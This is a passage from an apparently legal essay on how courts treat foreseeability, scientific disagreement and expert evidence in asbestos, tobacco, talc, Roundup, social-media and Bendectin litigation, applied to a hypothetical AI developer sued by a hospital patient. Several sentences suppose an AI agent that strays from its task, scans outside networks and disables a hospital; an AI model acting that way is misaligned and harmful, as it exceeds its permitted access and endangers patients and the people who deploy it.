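The court also doubted that a jury could decide what was knowable. A danger is knowable if a scientist could have discovered it with the research methods and tests of the time, even if none had. Each side would need experts in the history of science to speculate about what research could have shown in a given year. If the industry had spent too little on safety, the experts would also have to say what it would have learned by spending the right amount.

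*Beshada* would not stop an AI developer from using the state of the art as a defense to the hospital patient's negligence claim, because the court described it as "a negligence defense". The jury in her case would have to hold the kind of inquiry that the court wanted to avoid. But the court's point about research matters in negligence too, because *Borel* requires manufacturers to test. Only a few companies can examine the most capable AI models before release, so what is known about those models' dangers depends heavily on what these companies choose to study. It would be odd if a developer could defend itself by pointing to a gap in knowledge that only it could have filled.

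### Early studies and rival experts in Feldman

Two years later, the New Jersey Supreme Court retreated in a drug case, *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). The experts in that case disagreed over what a manufacturer should have concluded from a handful of early studies.

Carol Ann Feldman's father, a doctor, said he gave her the antibiotic Declomycin several times between 1960, when she was a baby, and the end of 1963. Her permanent teeth came through grey, and she sued the manufacturer for failing to warn doctors of this side effect. Declomycin belongs to a family of drugs called tetracyclines. A 1956 article had reported that tetracycline built up in the growing bones and teeth of mice. A 1959 article had reported dark staining in 40 of 50 children with cystic fibrosis who had taken massive doses.

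Her expert thought the company should have started to investigate by 1956. The company's expert, who discussed much the same papers, replied that all the cases of staining published before 1962 involved cystic fibrosis patients on massive doses, and that some of the animal studies had found fluorescence rather than staining. He thought only controlled studies of many well-documented cases could have shown whether Declomycin stained permanent teeth.

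The court held drug companies liable for failing to warn of dangers that they knew or should have known about, which made the state-of-the-art defence available again. Like the Fifth Circuit, it held the manufacturer to the standard of an expert in its field. It then asked whether the available information supported "a reasonable inference that the danger is likely to exist". That information need not come from scientists, and enough complaints from doctors or consumers could alone require a warning. The court also cited decisions and a federal labelling policy that called for warnings before studies had established cause and effect. A company that waits for the controlled studies the defence expert wanted may therefore warn too late.

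A plaintiff who relies on a minority of experts would still find it hard to show that a danger was "likely to exist." One worrying paper might be a good reason to investigate without showing that the danger is likely. The court left it to a new trial to decide whether the studies published before 1962 had been enough.

The court found the evidence overwhelming that after November 1962 the company knew enough to warn doctors. In that month the company wrote to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, and proposed a warning about stained teeth for all its tetracyclines. The FDA approved one for the others but said that there was practically no specific clinical evidence against Declomycin. The company kept selling Declomycin without the warning until December 1963. The court saw nothing in the FDA's rules that had stopped the company from warning doctors.

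So the regulator's doubts did not protect a company that had concluded the danger was real. The same reasoning could apply to an AI developer whose own staff had concluded that an agent was likely to damage outside networks, even if outside experts were unconvinced. *Feldman* also says that a manufacturer that learns of a danger after selling a product may have to take reasonable steps to warn the people who already have it.

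The court also put the burden of proof on the manufacturer in strict liability claims, so the manufacturer must prove that the information was not reasonably available. In negligence, the plaintiff must prove that the manufacturer should have known. If the jury can't decide between the experts, the party with the burden of proof loses. In a negligence claim, that would be the hospital patient.

*Feldman* restricted *Beshada* to its own circumstances without overruling it. In *In re Asbestos Litigation* (1986), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey therefore held that New Jersey law still denied asbestos manufacturers the state-of-the-art defence, a strange result given that the makers of Declomycin could use it.

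### When a manufacturer's own tests contradict other scientists

Most states that considered the question required manufacturers to warn only of dangers they could have known about. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991), the California Supreme Court confirmed that California followed this rule. Carl Anderson had worked as a shipyard electrician from 1941 to 1976, often near people installing or removing asbestos insulation. The court held that the manufacturers could offer evidence that nobody could have known of the danger when they sold their products, because a manufacturer can't warn of something unknowable. Without this limit, it said, a manufacturer would in effect insure everyone who used its products.

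Anderson had argued that the limit would in effect bring negligence into strict liability. The court replied that the two still differed in an important way. To prove negligence, a plaintiff must show that a reasonably prudent manufacturer would have known of the risk and warned about it. In strict liability, the plaintiff need only show that the risk was known or knowable from the "generally recognized and prevailing best" science of the time, even if the manufacturer's decision not to warn was reasonable.

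The court gave the example of a manufacturer that decides not to warn of a risk. That decision might be reasonable, the court said, if the company's own tests had contradicted other scientists' findings. Such a company "might escape liability under negligence principles", but it has "no such leeway" under strict liability.

This is probably the most helpful passage in the asbestos cases for an AI developer that disagrees with its critics. Suppose the developer in the hospital case had run thousands of trials in which its agent never touched a network outside its task, while other researchers reported that similar agents sometimes did. The developer could cite *Anderson* to argue that it reasonably believed its own results. Its position would be worse if a court treated the agent as a product and applied California's strict liability rule, because the developer could then be liable for failing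 to warn of a risk that other scientists had found.

However, the passage has limited weight. Anderson had dropped his negligence claim before trial, so the court did not need to decide how such a claim would fare, and its remark does not bind later courts. The court also said only that the manufacturer "might" escape liability. A jury would presumably want to know whether the manufacturer's tests were good enough to justify trusting them over everyone else's. If a company had relied on something like the 1945 shipyard survey, a plaintiff's expert could easily explain why the survey had found so few cases. The passage would not help a developer that had run no tests and had simply preferred the experts who said its agent was safe, and under *Borel* the absence of tests would count against that developer.

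*Anderson* is less clear about the opposite situation, in which a few outside scientists see a danger that most of their colleagues deny. "Generally recognized" suggests that a lone dissenter is not enough. "Prevailing best" could mean the view most scientists hold or the view with the best evidence, which can differ when a field is changing quickly. The court did not explain how to apply the phrase when opinion is divided, and the asbestos cases gave it little reason to.

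Justice Stanley Mosk, who agreed with only part of the decision, proposed a simpler rule. If the plaintiff proved that a manufacturer actually knew of the danger, the beliefs of the rest of the industry and the scientific community would be irrelevant. If the plaintiff could show only that the manufacturer should have known, the manufacturer could respond with contrary scientific evidence. The majority did not adopt this rule, though the result in *Feldman* is close to it. Under Mosk's rule, expert disagreement would help an AI developer with no firm view of its own much more than one that had privately concluded that the danger was real.

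### The English cases on light exposure

The English asbestos cases are mostly ordinary negligence claims against employers, rather than claims under European product liability law, which has its own defence for defects that nobody could have discovered. The starting point for these negligence claims is a 1968 judgment summarised in XpertHR's *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold (Bolts and Nuts) Ltd*. A factory worker had died of cancer after mineral oil soaked his clothes every day for years. His employer knew of the risk but had not told its workers about it or arranged regular medical examinations.

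Under the judge's test, quoted by the barristers at St John's Chambers (2018), an employer must act as a reasonable and prudent employer would, "taking positive thought for the safety of his workers" in light of what he knows or ought to know. He may follow a common practice that has caused no trouble, unless common sense or newer knowledge shows that it is clearly bad. Where knowledge is developing, he must keep reasonably up to date and not be too slow to act on what he learns. An employer who knows more than most about a risk may have to take more precautions than others. Solicitors Journal's *Letting the dust settle* reports that the UK Supreme Court approved a modified form of the test in 2011.

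This is close to the standard in *Borel*, but the English courts have been stricter about the amount of exposure. *White*, the 2024 decision, dealt with two men who died of mesothelioma about sixty years after breathing small amounts of asbestos. Thomas White worked in a hospital laboratory between 1949 and 1960, where soft asbestos mats under the Bunsen burners gave off a little dust. The trial judge found that he was exposed for no more than 12 minutes a working day. Derek Cuthbert worked on a building site in the late 1950s, near carpenters who sometimes cut asbestos boards, and spent perhaps ten minutes a day sweeping up.

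White's exposure had materially increased his risk of the disease, which was enough for causation, but his family lost because the hospital could not have known at the time that such light exposure was dangerous. Research before 1960 had shown that long, heavy exposure was dangerous, but scientists did not establish that light exposure could cause mesothelioma until the mid-1960s. The Court of Appeal dismissed both families' appeals, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the cases, according to LexisNexis' *Supreme Court refuses permission to appeal in low-level exposure mesothelioma cases*.

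The judge in Cuthbert's case accepted that nobody in the 1950s knew of a safe level of asbestos dust, but he did not think that this made every exposure a foreseeable danger. The families had a good argument that when the safe level is unknown, a careful employer should reduce exposure as far as is reasonably practicable. However, the earlier decisions that seemed to support it had involved much more dust. People who worry about AI often make a similar argument. By analogy, a court might not accept that a developer must guard against every failure of an AI agent merely because nobody has proved the agent safe. The plaintiff would still need evidence pointing to a danger in the kind of use that injured her.

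The judge in White's case said that even a small chance of a fatal illness counts as a danger if it is real and not fanciful. The judge in Cuthbert's case added that an employer need only have foreseen some injury to the lungs, not mesothelioma in particular.

Official limits are evidence of what an employer should have foreseen, but they are not conclusive. In 1970 the British government issued a guidance note on asbestos dust, and a judge later treated its figures as the test of foreseeability. In *Bussey v 00654701 Ltd* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that this was a mistake and allowed a widow's appeal. The judge in Cuthbert's case used the 1970 figures more cautiously. Cuthbert had breathed dust at a level far below even this later limit, and the judge thought this was strong, though not conclusive, evidence for the employer. An AI developer that had met a government testing standard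 could expect a court to treat its compliance in a similar way.

The English judges also came closer than the American ones to saying how a court should treat a minority view. In White's case, the trial judge asked what the hospital would have heard if it had sought advice in the 1950s, and the Court of Appeal agreed that the question was relevant. The trial judge accepted that an adviser might have told the hospital to get rid of the mats. But he thought the adviser would more likely have seen no cause for concern, because schools and other places were still using similar mats, and he dismissed the claim. On this approach, a few cautious experts would not have been enough to make the danger foreseeable. However, he had heard only one side's evidence on this, because White's family had not served their own expert report.

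Neither of these defendants, a hospital and a building company, made asbestos, and nobody expected them to know as much about it as a manufacturer or to run experiments on it. In the AI case, they resemble the supplier that gave the agent its routine job more than the company that built the agent. A frontier developer employs many of the specialists whose advice a careful company would seek. If the hospital patient sued in England, the judge could ask what those specialists had told the developer before the release. Under *Stokes*, their greater knowledge might require the developer to take greater precautions.

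## Does it help a company to say that the science is unsettled?

The asbestos companies mostly argued that, although their dust was deadly, nobody could have known it at the time. Cigarette companies went further and said for decades that nobody knew whether smoking caused cancer. That claim won them their early cases but later became some of the best evidence against them. Companies selling talc, weedkiller and social media have since made similar arguments, some with much better scientific support, with mixed results.

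### How cigarette makers won the early cases

Frank Lartigue began smoking in 1899, at age nine, and smoked for 55 years before dying of lung cancer in 1955. His widow sued R. J. Reynolds and Liggett & Myers, and a jury found for the companies. The Fifth Circuit upheld the verdict in *Lartigue v. R. J. Reynolds Tobacco Company* (1963). The court thought that each side had made a convincing case on whether smoking caused the cancer. The trial judge was sure that the jurors had simply decided that Lartigue's widow had failed to prove that it did.

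The judge had also told the jurors that the companies could have known of the danger only if medical science knew of it and had made it public before Lartigue's cancer began. The Fifth Circuit thought this was fair, because a company can't be negligent for ignoring studies that nobody has published. On strict liability, it said a manufacturer was "not an insurer against the unknowable".

The trial judge did tell the jurors to consider whether the companies should have investigated how their products affected people. Judge John Minor Wisdom, who wrote the *Lartigue* opinion, put much more emphasis on that duty when he wrote *Borel* ten years later. But the *Lartigue* instruction about public knowledge rested on the assumption that a cigarette company knew no more than the medical journals had published.

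Edwin Green's family lost their negligence claim against the American Tobacco Company even though the jury found that its cigarettes had caused the lung cancer that killed him. He had smoked one to three packs of Lucky Strikes a day since the mid-1920s. Eight doctors testified for each side at the first trial, and the jury found that the company could not have known of the danger by February 1956, when Green's doctors discovered the disease. The family appealed only on implied warranty, a promise of fitness that the law reads into a sale. Florida's highest court ruled that the company's knowledge was irrelevant to that claim. In *Green v. American Tobacco Company* (1963), the Fifth Circuit therefore ordered a second trial on whether cigarettes were reasonably safe for the public in general.

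That trial took place in 1964, the year in which the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. The judge kept the report out of evidence. The company's doctors testified that nobody knew the cause of cancer, and one said he knew of no "actual proven fundamental link" between it and cigarettes. The company won again. In *Green v. American Tobacco Company* (1968), a Fifth Circuit panel reversed the verdict because this testimony contradicted what the first jury had decided, but the full court restored the verdict the following year. In another smoker's case, the Fifth Circuit (1970) still considered itself bound by *Lartigue*.

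The doctors' answer was misleading even if they sincerely believed it. Ernest Wynder, a cancer researcher who testified for Green's family, put a very heavy smoker's risk of lung cancer at no less than twenty times a non-smoker's. A scientist can establish that increase in risk without knowing how a tumour starts. Similarly, an AI developer could truthfully say that nobody fully understands why agents stray from their tasks, but the patient in the hospital case would need to show only that a reasonable developer would have known that agents stray.

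### What the companies' own files changed

In January 1954, most of the large American cigarette makers published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. Researchers had recently produced tumours by painting tobacco tar on the skin of mice. The companies replied that authorities did not agree on the cause of lung cancer and that there was no proof that smoking was one of the causes. They said they believed their products were not injurious and promised to pay for research.

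The *Green* jury found that American Tobacco could not have known of the danger even two years after signing this statement. A company can hardly say it had never heard of a risk after buying newspaper space to dispute it. But it could still say that it had considered the evidence and honestly found it weak. To rebut that, a plaintiff had to find out what the company had really thought.

Rose Cipollone's lawyers were among the first to show a jury a large number of internal tobacco industry documents. She had smoked for about forty years and died of lung cancer in 1984. One document was a confidential 1961 memo in which a consulting firm working for Liggett listed cancer-causing materials in cigarette tobacco. In 1988 a federal jury in New Jersey awarded her husband $400,000, the first damages any jury had awarded against a cigarette maker.

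Despite the documents, the jury rejected the claims of fraud and conspiracy. It found that Liggett should have warned smokers before 1966, when warnings on packets became compulsory, but it also found Rose Cipollone 80% responsible for her own illness, which defeated the failure-to-warn claim. The award therefore rested on promises in Liggett's advertising. An appeals court overturned it in 1990, and the family dropped the case two years later.

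The fullest findings came in *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), a civil racketeering case that the federal government brought against the main cigarette companies. After a trial of about nine months without a jury, Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had known for decades that smoking caused disease and had publicly denied it. She also found that they had used the research programme they had promised in 1954 partly for public relations, to keep the question looking open. An appeals court upheld her main findings in 2009. Because this was a fraud case, the court did not decide what a careful company should have foreseen. But the findings showed that the assumption in *Lartigue* was wrong. If a company knows more than the public, the date when a journal published the evidence is a poor guide to when the company could have foreseen the harm.

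### When scientists really do disagree

A company's internal documents about how to answer its critics can look much the same whether or not the company is lying. In 1997 a consultant wrote to the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary that made Johnson's Baby Powder. He criticised a trade group for saying that studies had found no real association between talc and ovarian cancer, when at least nine had found a statistically significant one. He warned that the public might come to see talc companies, like cigarette makers, as "denying the obvious". A plaintiff's lawyer could use that line to great effect, but the consultant thought the public would be mistaken, because the industry could accurately say that the study results were inconsistent and inconclusive.

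The letter was evidence in *Echeverria v. Johnson & Johnson*, which the California Court of Appeal decided in 2019. Eva Echeverria had used the powder two or three times a day from 1965, when she was 11, until 2016. Doctors diagnosed her with ovarian cancer in 2007. Her only claim was that Johnson & Johnson and the subsidiary had negligently failed to warn her. The jury awarded $70 million in compensation and $347 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant for malicious or reckless conduct. The trial judge threw out the whole award.

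The appeals court agreed that the parent company was not liable. The company had stopped making the powder in 1967, and the first study of a link between talc and ovarian cancer in human populations appeared in 1982. Echeverria relied on a 1964 memo in which a company scientist remarked that the vagina did not safely absorb talc. The court held that knowing of some danger was "a far cry" from knowing of a cancer risk. She also objected that the trial judge had required proof that the company should have known talc "more probably than not" caused cancer. The appeals court did not rely on that test, because nobody had suspected a link by 1967. It therefore left open how much suspicion is enough, which the parties in an AI case would probably dispute.

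The subsidiary's position was different, because it sold the powder while researchers published more than thirty further studies. In 2006 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified genital use of talc as "possibly carcinogenic". The US National Cancer Institute listed it as a risk factor in 2014 and 2015, then said in 2017 that the weight of the evidence did not support an association. The court thought a jury could reasonably find the subsidiary negligent on this evidence. But it also upheld the judge's order for a new trial, because the experts disagreed so much that another jury could reasonably find for the subsidiary. They disagreed about both general causation (whether talc can cause ovarian cancer) and specific causation (whether it caused the plaintiff's).

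The disagreement helped the company most with punitive damages. To win them in California, a plaintiff must prove malice, fraud or oppression by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than "more likely than not". If the company did not mean to hurt anyone, malice requires despicable conduct and a conscious disregard of other people's safety. The California Court of Appeal held that the subsidiary's conduct was not malice, although the jury could infer that the subsidiary had cared only about avoiding the conclusion that talc causes cancer. Its staff had discussed a project to "defend talc" and looked for helpful scientists to take part in official reviews.

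The court gave several reasons, which together make a fair test of whether a company's doubts are honest. The subsidiary knew nothing about the danger that scientists didn't. Its criticisms of the studies largely matched those of independent bodies, including IARC and the FDA. The epidemiologist who testified for Echeverria had chaired the IARC group on talc in 2006, and admitted that he too had thought the evidence insufficient at the time. A study published in 2013, six years after Echeverria's diagnosis, had done much to change his mind. Her cancer doctor had never warned patients about talc before the lawsuit.

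The court said the company had refused to accept that talc causes cancer at a time when the experts had not yet accepted it either. It said a jury could call that refusal "unreasonable and negligent", but not despicable. For comparison, the court cited *Boeken v. Philip Morris* (2005), in which another California appeals court allowed a smoker $50 million in punitive damages.

A company can't rely on *Echeverria* indefinitely, because the decision depended on what scientists believed at the time. In 2024 IARC moved talc up a category, to "probably carcinogenic". That would make it harder to defend a company that did today what the defendant did before 2007. It would not make the defendant's earlier conduct malicious, since the court refused to infer malice from evidence that appeared after the injury.

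### Why regulators' approval did not save Monsanto

Monsanto, now owned by Bayer, had more official support than the talc company. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has consistently concluded that glyphosate, long the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup, is not likely to cause cancer in humans. Regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union agree, but IARC classified it as a probable carcinogen in 2015. Monsanto still lost three appeals, so disagreement among outside bodies is not enough to prevent punitive damages.

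| Case | Punitive damages from the jury | After reductions by the courts |
|---|---|---|
| *Johnson* (California, 2020) | $250 million | About $10 million |
| *Hardeman* (federal court, 2021) | $75 million | $20 million |
| *Pilliod* (California, 2021) | $2 billion | About $69 million |

In *Johnson v. Monsanto Co.*, the California Court of Appeal let a man with non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer, keep his verdict, although Monsanto attacked almost every part of it. The plaintiffs in *Pilliod* were a married couple who both had the disease. Monsanto's *Pilliod Petition for Review* (2021) cited the talc decision, but the California Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

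Edwin Hardeman stopped using Roundup in 2012, three years before the IARC decision, so Monsanto's response to that decision can't explain why a jury could punish it for his injury. The trial judge, Vince Chhabria, noted that, unlike in the tobacco cases, there was no evidence that the company had known glyphosate caused cancer and hidden it. But he thought the jury could punish Monsanto because it had focused on attacking people who raised concerns and shown little interest in whether they were right.

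The evidence about testing supported that view. In 1999 an outside toxicologist hired by Monsanto recommended further studies of whether glyphosate damages genes, and a company scientist told colleagues that Monsanto was not going to do them, though its witnesses said it later did some of that work. In 2003 a company toxicologist wrote that staff could not say Roundup was not a carcinogen, because Monsanto had not done the necessary tests on the finished product. The lack of those tests also weakened the argument that regulators had approved the product, because much of the favourable research was about glyphosate alone and the plaintiffs had been exposed to the whole mixture.

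The Roundup and talc decisions are hard to reconcile completely. Both companies faced divided experts, watched for bad news and tried to influence what scientists wrote. The best distinction is probably that the Roundup juries had stronger evidence that the company had avoided finding out whether its product was dangerous. An AI developer would look more like Monsanto than like the talc company if it relied on optimistic outside experts while refusing to run tests that its own advisers had recommended.

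In 2026 the US Supreme Court gave the EPA's approval a much stronger effect, for a reason unrelated to foreseeability. Hjelmaas explains the decision, *Monsanto v. Durnell*, in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*. A Missouri jury had awarded John Durnell $1.25 million because Roundup's label carried no cancer warning. Federal pesticide law forbids states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. The EPA had approved the label, and Monsanto could not change it without the agency's permission. The court therefore held 7–2 that federal law barred the claim. The dissenting judges thought that Missouri law imposed no new requirement, because federal law already prohibits labels without adequate warnings.

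The court did not decide whether glyphosate causes cancer or whether Monsanto should have foreseen it. The FDA's doubts gave no such protection to the drug maker in *Feldman*, which had been free to warn doctors. Congress has passed no comparable law on what AI developers must tell their users, so a developer with a favourable government test result would be in much the same position as that drug maker.

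After *Durnell*, the Supreme Court returned a California man's Roundup award to the lower courts, according to Law360's *High Court Sends Back $28M Roundup Verdict After Durnell*. *Durnell* also cleared the way for a $7.25 billion settlement of thousands of other claims, Law360's *Monsanto Wins High Court Fight Over Roundup Cancer Warnings* reports.

Plaintiffs can still bring claims that don't depend on the label. In September 2026, lawyers for three women with cancer told a St. Louis jury that Monsanto had failed to test Roundup adequately, as Claims Journal's *Bayer Faces Trial Test of Remaining Roundup Claims After Supreme Court Win* (2026) reports. They also accused the company of ghostwriting scientific papers. They asked for $10 million to $30 million for each woman, according to Law360's *Monsanto Cleared In Latest Roundup Trial After $90M Ask*, but the jury found for Monsanto in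 October. The jurors may have thought the testing was adequate, or they may have doubted that Roundup caused the cancers, which the plaintiffs also had to prove.

### Social media companies and their own research

The social media cases are the closest of these to AI, because they concern software and an injury with many possible causes. Researchers disagree about whether social media damages young people's mental health. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population, although it could harm some of them.

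Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had also studied the question. In 2021 a former employee leaked its internal research. According to a 2019 slide, Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that the research relied on what teenagers said about themselves. Those objections are scientifically reasonable, but it is difficult for a company to argue that nobody could have foreseen a harm its own researchers were measuring.

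In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. The jury had to decide whether the companies' carelessness was a substantial factor in harming her, not whether social media harms teenagers in general. Social media could seriously harm a few people even if its average effect were close to zero.

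The day before, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children. Because these were civil penalties under the state's consumer protection law, the state did not need to prove that any particular child had been injured.

The largest sum came from Meta's settlement of a lawsuit that 29 states filed in 2023. The states alleged that Meta designed features such as infinite scrolling and notifications to keep children on its platforms for as long as possible. The case went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California. On August 26, 2026, before its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was due to testify, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). TechSpot's *Meta agrees to pay up to $18 billion to end trial* (2026) puts the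 maximum at $18 billion. ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that Meta also agreed to change Instagram and Facebook.

A settlement does not decide whether the harm was foreseeable, and Meta may have paid to avoid a larger loss or more damaging testimony. But the settlement still shows that Meta expected little protection from the scientific dispute.

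### The pattern, and the cases that do not fit

A company is safest if scientists had not yet suspected the danger and it knew no more than they did, as with Johnson & Johnson in 1967. Once scientists suspect a danger but disagree about it, a jury could decide either way on negligence. The disagreement helps the company more against punitive damages than against a finding of negligence, provided that its public position matched what it believed and what independent experts were saying. It helps much less if the company privately accepted the danger or avoided finding out.

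The clearest exception is the California Court of Appeal's *McNeal v. Whittaker, Clark & Daniels, Inc.* (2022). Willie McNeal used Old Spice talcum powder almost every day from 1958 to 1980 and developed mesothelioma in 2017. Whittaker, which supplied the talc, had test results from 1972 and 1973 showing asbestos in some of its samples. In 1976 it reported 74 negative results to the FDA and left out the positive ones. The jury awarded $3 million in punitive damages. Whittaker did not contest the finding of negligence, but the appeals court struck out the punitive award because the evidence did not show that any of the company's officers or managers had acted with malice.

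This looks like the kind of concealment for which courts punished the cigarette companies, but the difference is probably in what Whittaker knew. It knew that some of its talc contained traces of asbestos and that enough asbestos was dangerous, but the court pointed out that scientists did not connect talcum powder with mesothelioma until 1994. Punitive damages in California require that a company knew its conduct would probably have dangerous consequences, and a worrying test result does not always show that it did.

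Judges have continued to apply that standard strictly. In March 2026, a Los Angeles judge struck out $950 million in punitive damages against Johnson & Johnson in another mesothelioma case because there was no clear and convincing evidence of malice. She left the jury's finding on causation in place, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge vacates $950M in punitive damages in Johnson & Johnson talc verdict* (2026).

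Suppose the developer in the hospital case had a log showing that its agent had once scanned a network outside its task, and it released the agent without disclosing the log. *McNeal* suggests that the developer could be negligent and still avoid punitive damages, because one scan does not show that the agent would probably disable a hospital. The Roundup cases suggest that the result could change if the developer's engineers had then asked for more tests and managers had refused because they did not want to know the answer.

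## When may a jury hear disputed expert evidence?

The juries in the talc and Roundup trials could choose between opposing experts only because judges had let both sides' experts testify. A judge who finds an expert's evidence unreliable can keep it from the jury. If the plaintiff has no other expert on an essential point, the judge can then grant summary judgment for the defendant. The hospital patient's experts must therefore satisfy a judge that their evidence is reliable before a jury can weigh it against the evidence of the developer's experts.

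### From lie detectors to Bendectin

For most of the twentieth century, many American courts asked whether an expert's field generally accepted the technique behind the testimony. The test came from *Frye v. United States* (1923). James Frye, on trial for murder, wanted an expert to tell the jury that an early lie detector, which measured blood pressure, showed he was telling the truth. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the judge's refusal because physiologists and psychologists did not yet generally accept the device. Judges find this test fairly easy to apply, since they only have to find out what the field thinks, but it can lead them to exclude correct testimony based on a technique the field has not yet accepted.

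The U.S. Supreme Court's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993) replaced the *Frye* test in the federal courts. Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller were born with limb defects, and their families blamed Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The families offered evidence from eight experts. Some had reanalysed other researchers' statistical studies and said they had found a link to birth defects, though none of the original researchers had reported one. Others relied on birth defects in laboratory animals or on Bendectin's chemical similarity to drugs already under suspicion.

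Every published study had concluded that Bendectin did not cause birth defects, and the drug still had FDA approval. Gross, in *Substance and Form in Scientific Evidence*, calls *Daubert*, on its face, about as easy a case as the Supreme Court gets. According to Schachtman Law's *The First Daubert Motion* (2026), the manufacturer's first motion asked for summary judgment without specifically asking the judge to exclude the experts, and the judge granted it.

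The Supreme Court sent the case back because the lower courts had used the wrong test. It held that a federal judge must decide whether the expert's evidence comes from reliable scientific methods, and whether it helps to resolve an issue in the case, which the Court called "fit". On reliability it listed four factors, none of them decisive:

- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and has done so
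- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential rate of error
- whether the field generally accepts it

The families lost again when the Ninth Circuit decided *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1995). Judge Alex Kozinski observed, with some discomfort, that judges "largely untrained in science" now had to settle disputes between distinguished scientists. He gave most weight to whether an expert's opinion came from research done independently of any lawsuit. None of the families' experts claimed to have studied Bendectin's effect on limbs before lawyers hired them, and none had published their work on the drug. They assured the court that their methods were sound but did not explain them.

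The court might have let most of them try again, but their evidence also failed on fit. Limb defects of this kind occur in roughly one birth in 1,000 anyway. Suppose a drug raised that to 1.5 in 1,000. The drug would then have caused a third of the defects among children whose mothers took it, and the rest would have occurred anyway. Without a way to tell the two groups apart, no child could prove that the drug was more likely than not the cause. The Ninth Circuit therefore required evidence that Bendectin more than doubled the risk, and none of the experts said that it did. Kozinski admitted that the rule would produce some unjust results, and said that a plaintiff could sometimes get round it by ruling out other causes in her own case.

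Before *Daubert*, juries and judges had reached inconsistent results on the same Bendectin research. In *Turpin v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1992), another federal appeals court observed that much the same evidence was being presented in one court after another. It found only one reported case that ultimately upheld a finding that the drug caused the injury.

Dissenting experts can pass the *Daubert* test more easily than this history suggests. The Ninth Circuit said that a method accepted by only a minority of scientists may be good enough if the expert can explain it and point to objective evidence, such as a published article, that other scientists use it. On that approach, the experts who warned about AI agents before the release would be better placed than the Bendectin experts, because those who gave the warnings formed their opinions before the patient had a claim.

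### How the federal test became stricter

In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed his lung cancer on PCBs, industrial chemicals that had contaminated the fluid he worked with. His experts cited studies in which infant mice developed a different cancer after massive doses, and studies of workers that either had not found a clear link or had involved other chemicals as well. The Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an expert's opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data. It also told appeals courts to defer to the trial judge on such questions. Two trial judges can therefore rule differently on the same expert and both be upheld on appeal.

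*Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the test to experts who rely on engineering or experience. A tyre had blown out on a minivan, killing a passenger. The family's expert inspected the worn, badly repaired tyre and blamed a defect because he saw too few signs of misuse. The Supreme Court upheld the decision to exclude his testimony and said an expert must be as rigorous in court as other experts in the field are in their ordinary work. Much of what people know about AI agents comes from engineers rather than journals, so the judge in the hospital case would probably apply *Kumho*. A safety engineer could testify from experience, but the judge might ask whether she would have relied on the same reasoning to approve or block a real release.

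Federal judges continued to disagree about how closely to examine an expert's factual support. A December 2023 amendment to Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony, was meant to settle this. The new text, printed in DiCello Levitt's *Unpacking Rule Changes on Expert Testimony*, requires the party calling the expert to show that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably. This was already the standard, but the Federalist Society's *A Brief Guide to the 2023 Amendments to the Federal Rules* notes that *Daubert* had mentioned it only in a footnote. According to a committee report quoted in Arnold & Porter's *Amended Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2023), the new wording also makes it clearer that judges may assess an expert's conclusions as well as the method.

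Lawyers disagree about how much the amendment changed. ALFA International's *The Standards for Admission of Expert Testimony* says it makes expert testimony harder to admit. The law firm Proskauer points to a court that considered the new wording and still admitted the plaintiffs' experts. The appeals courts may also be divided. According to a petition described in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Sommerville v. Union Carbide Corp*, the First and Fourth Circuits always leave attacks on an expert's factual basis to the jury, while five other circuits make the judge rule first. The Supreme Court declined to hear that case in May 2026. If the petition was right, the hospital patient's experts would be more likely to reach the jury in a federal court in Boston than in one in Houston.

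State courts follow their own states' rules on expert evidence. New York, Illinois and Pennsylvania, among others, still use versions of *Frye*, while many states have adopted something like *Daubert*. Negligence is a matter of state law, but a federal court applies Rule 702 when it hears a negligence claim because the parties come from different states. The Daubert and Schuller families sued in California state court, and the manufacturer then moved their cases to federal court.

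### When judges leave the choice to the jury

Some courts have been much more willing to let a jury choose between scientists. In *Ferebee v. Chevron Chemical Co.* (1984), a farm worker at a government research centre had sprayed the weedkiller paraquat and later died of lung scarring. Chevron argued that paraquat harms people quickly or not at all. The worker's doctors thought it had injured him slowly through his skin. They had examined him and run standard tests, but had few studies to cite. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the verdict for his family. It said judges have no special competence to resolve questions at the frontier of medicine, and an injured person does not have to wait for compensation until enough others have been hurt to produce a statistically significant result.

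The same court refused to apply *Ferebee* to Bendectin four years later, because by then researchers had published many studies of women who took the drug. The court sensibly treated an expert who contradicts extensive evidence about an old danger differently from one who reasons carefully from thin evidence about a new one. Evidence about AI agents is mostly thin, so *Ferebee* would help the hospital patient, although its permissive language predates *Daubert* and federal judges now require more from experts.

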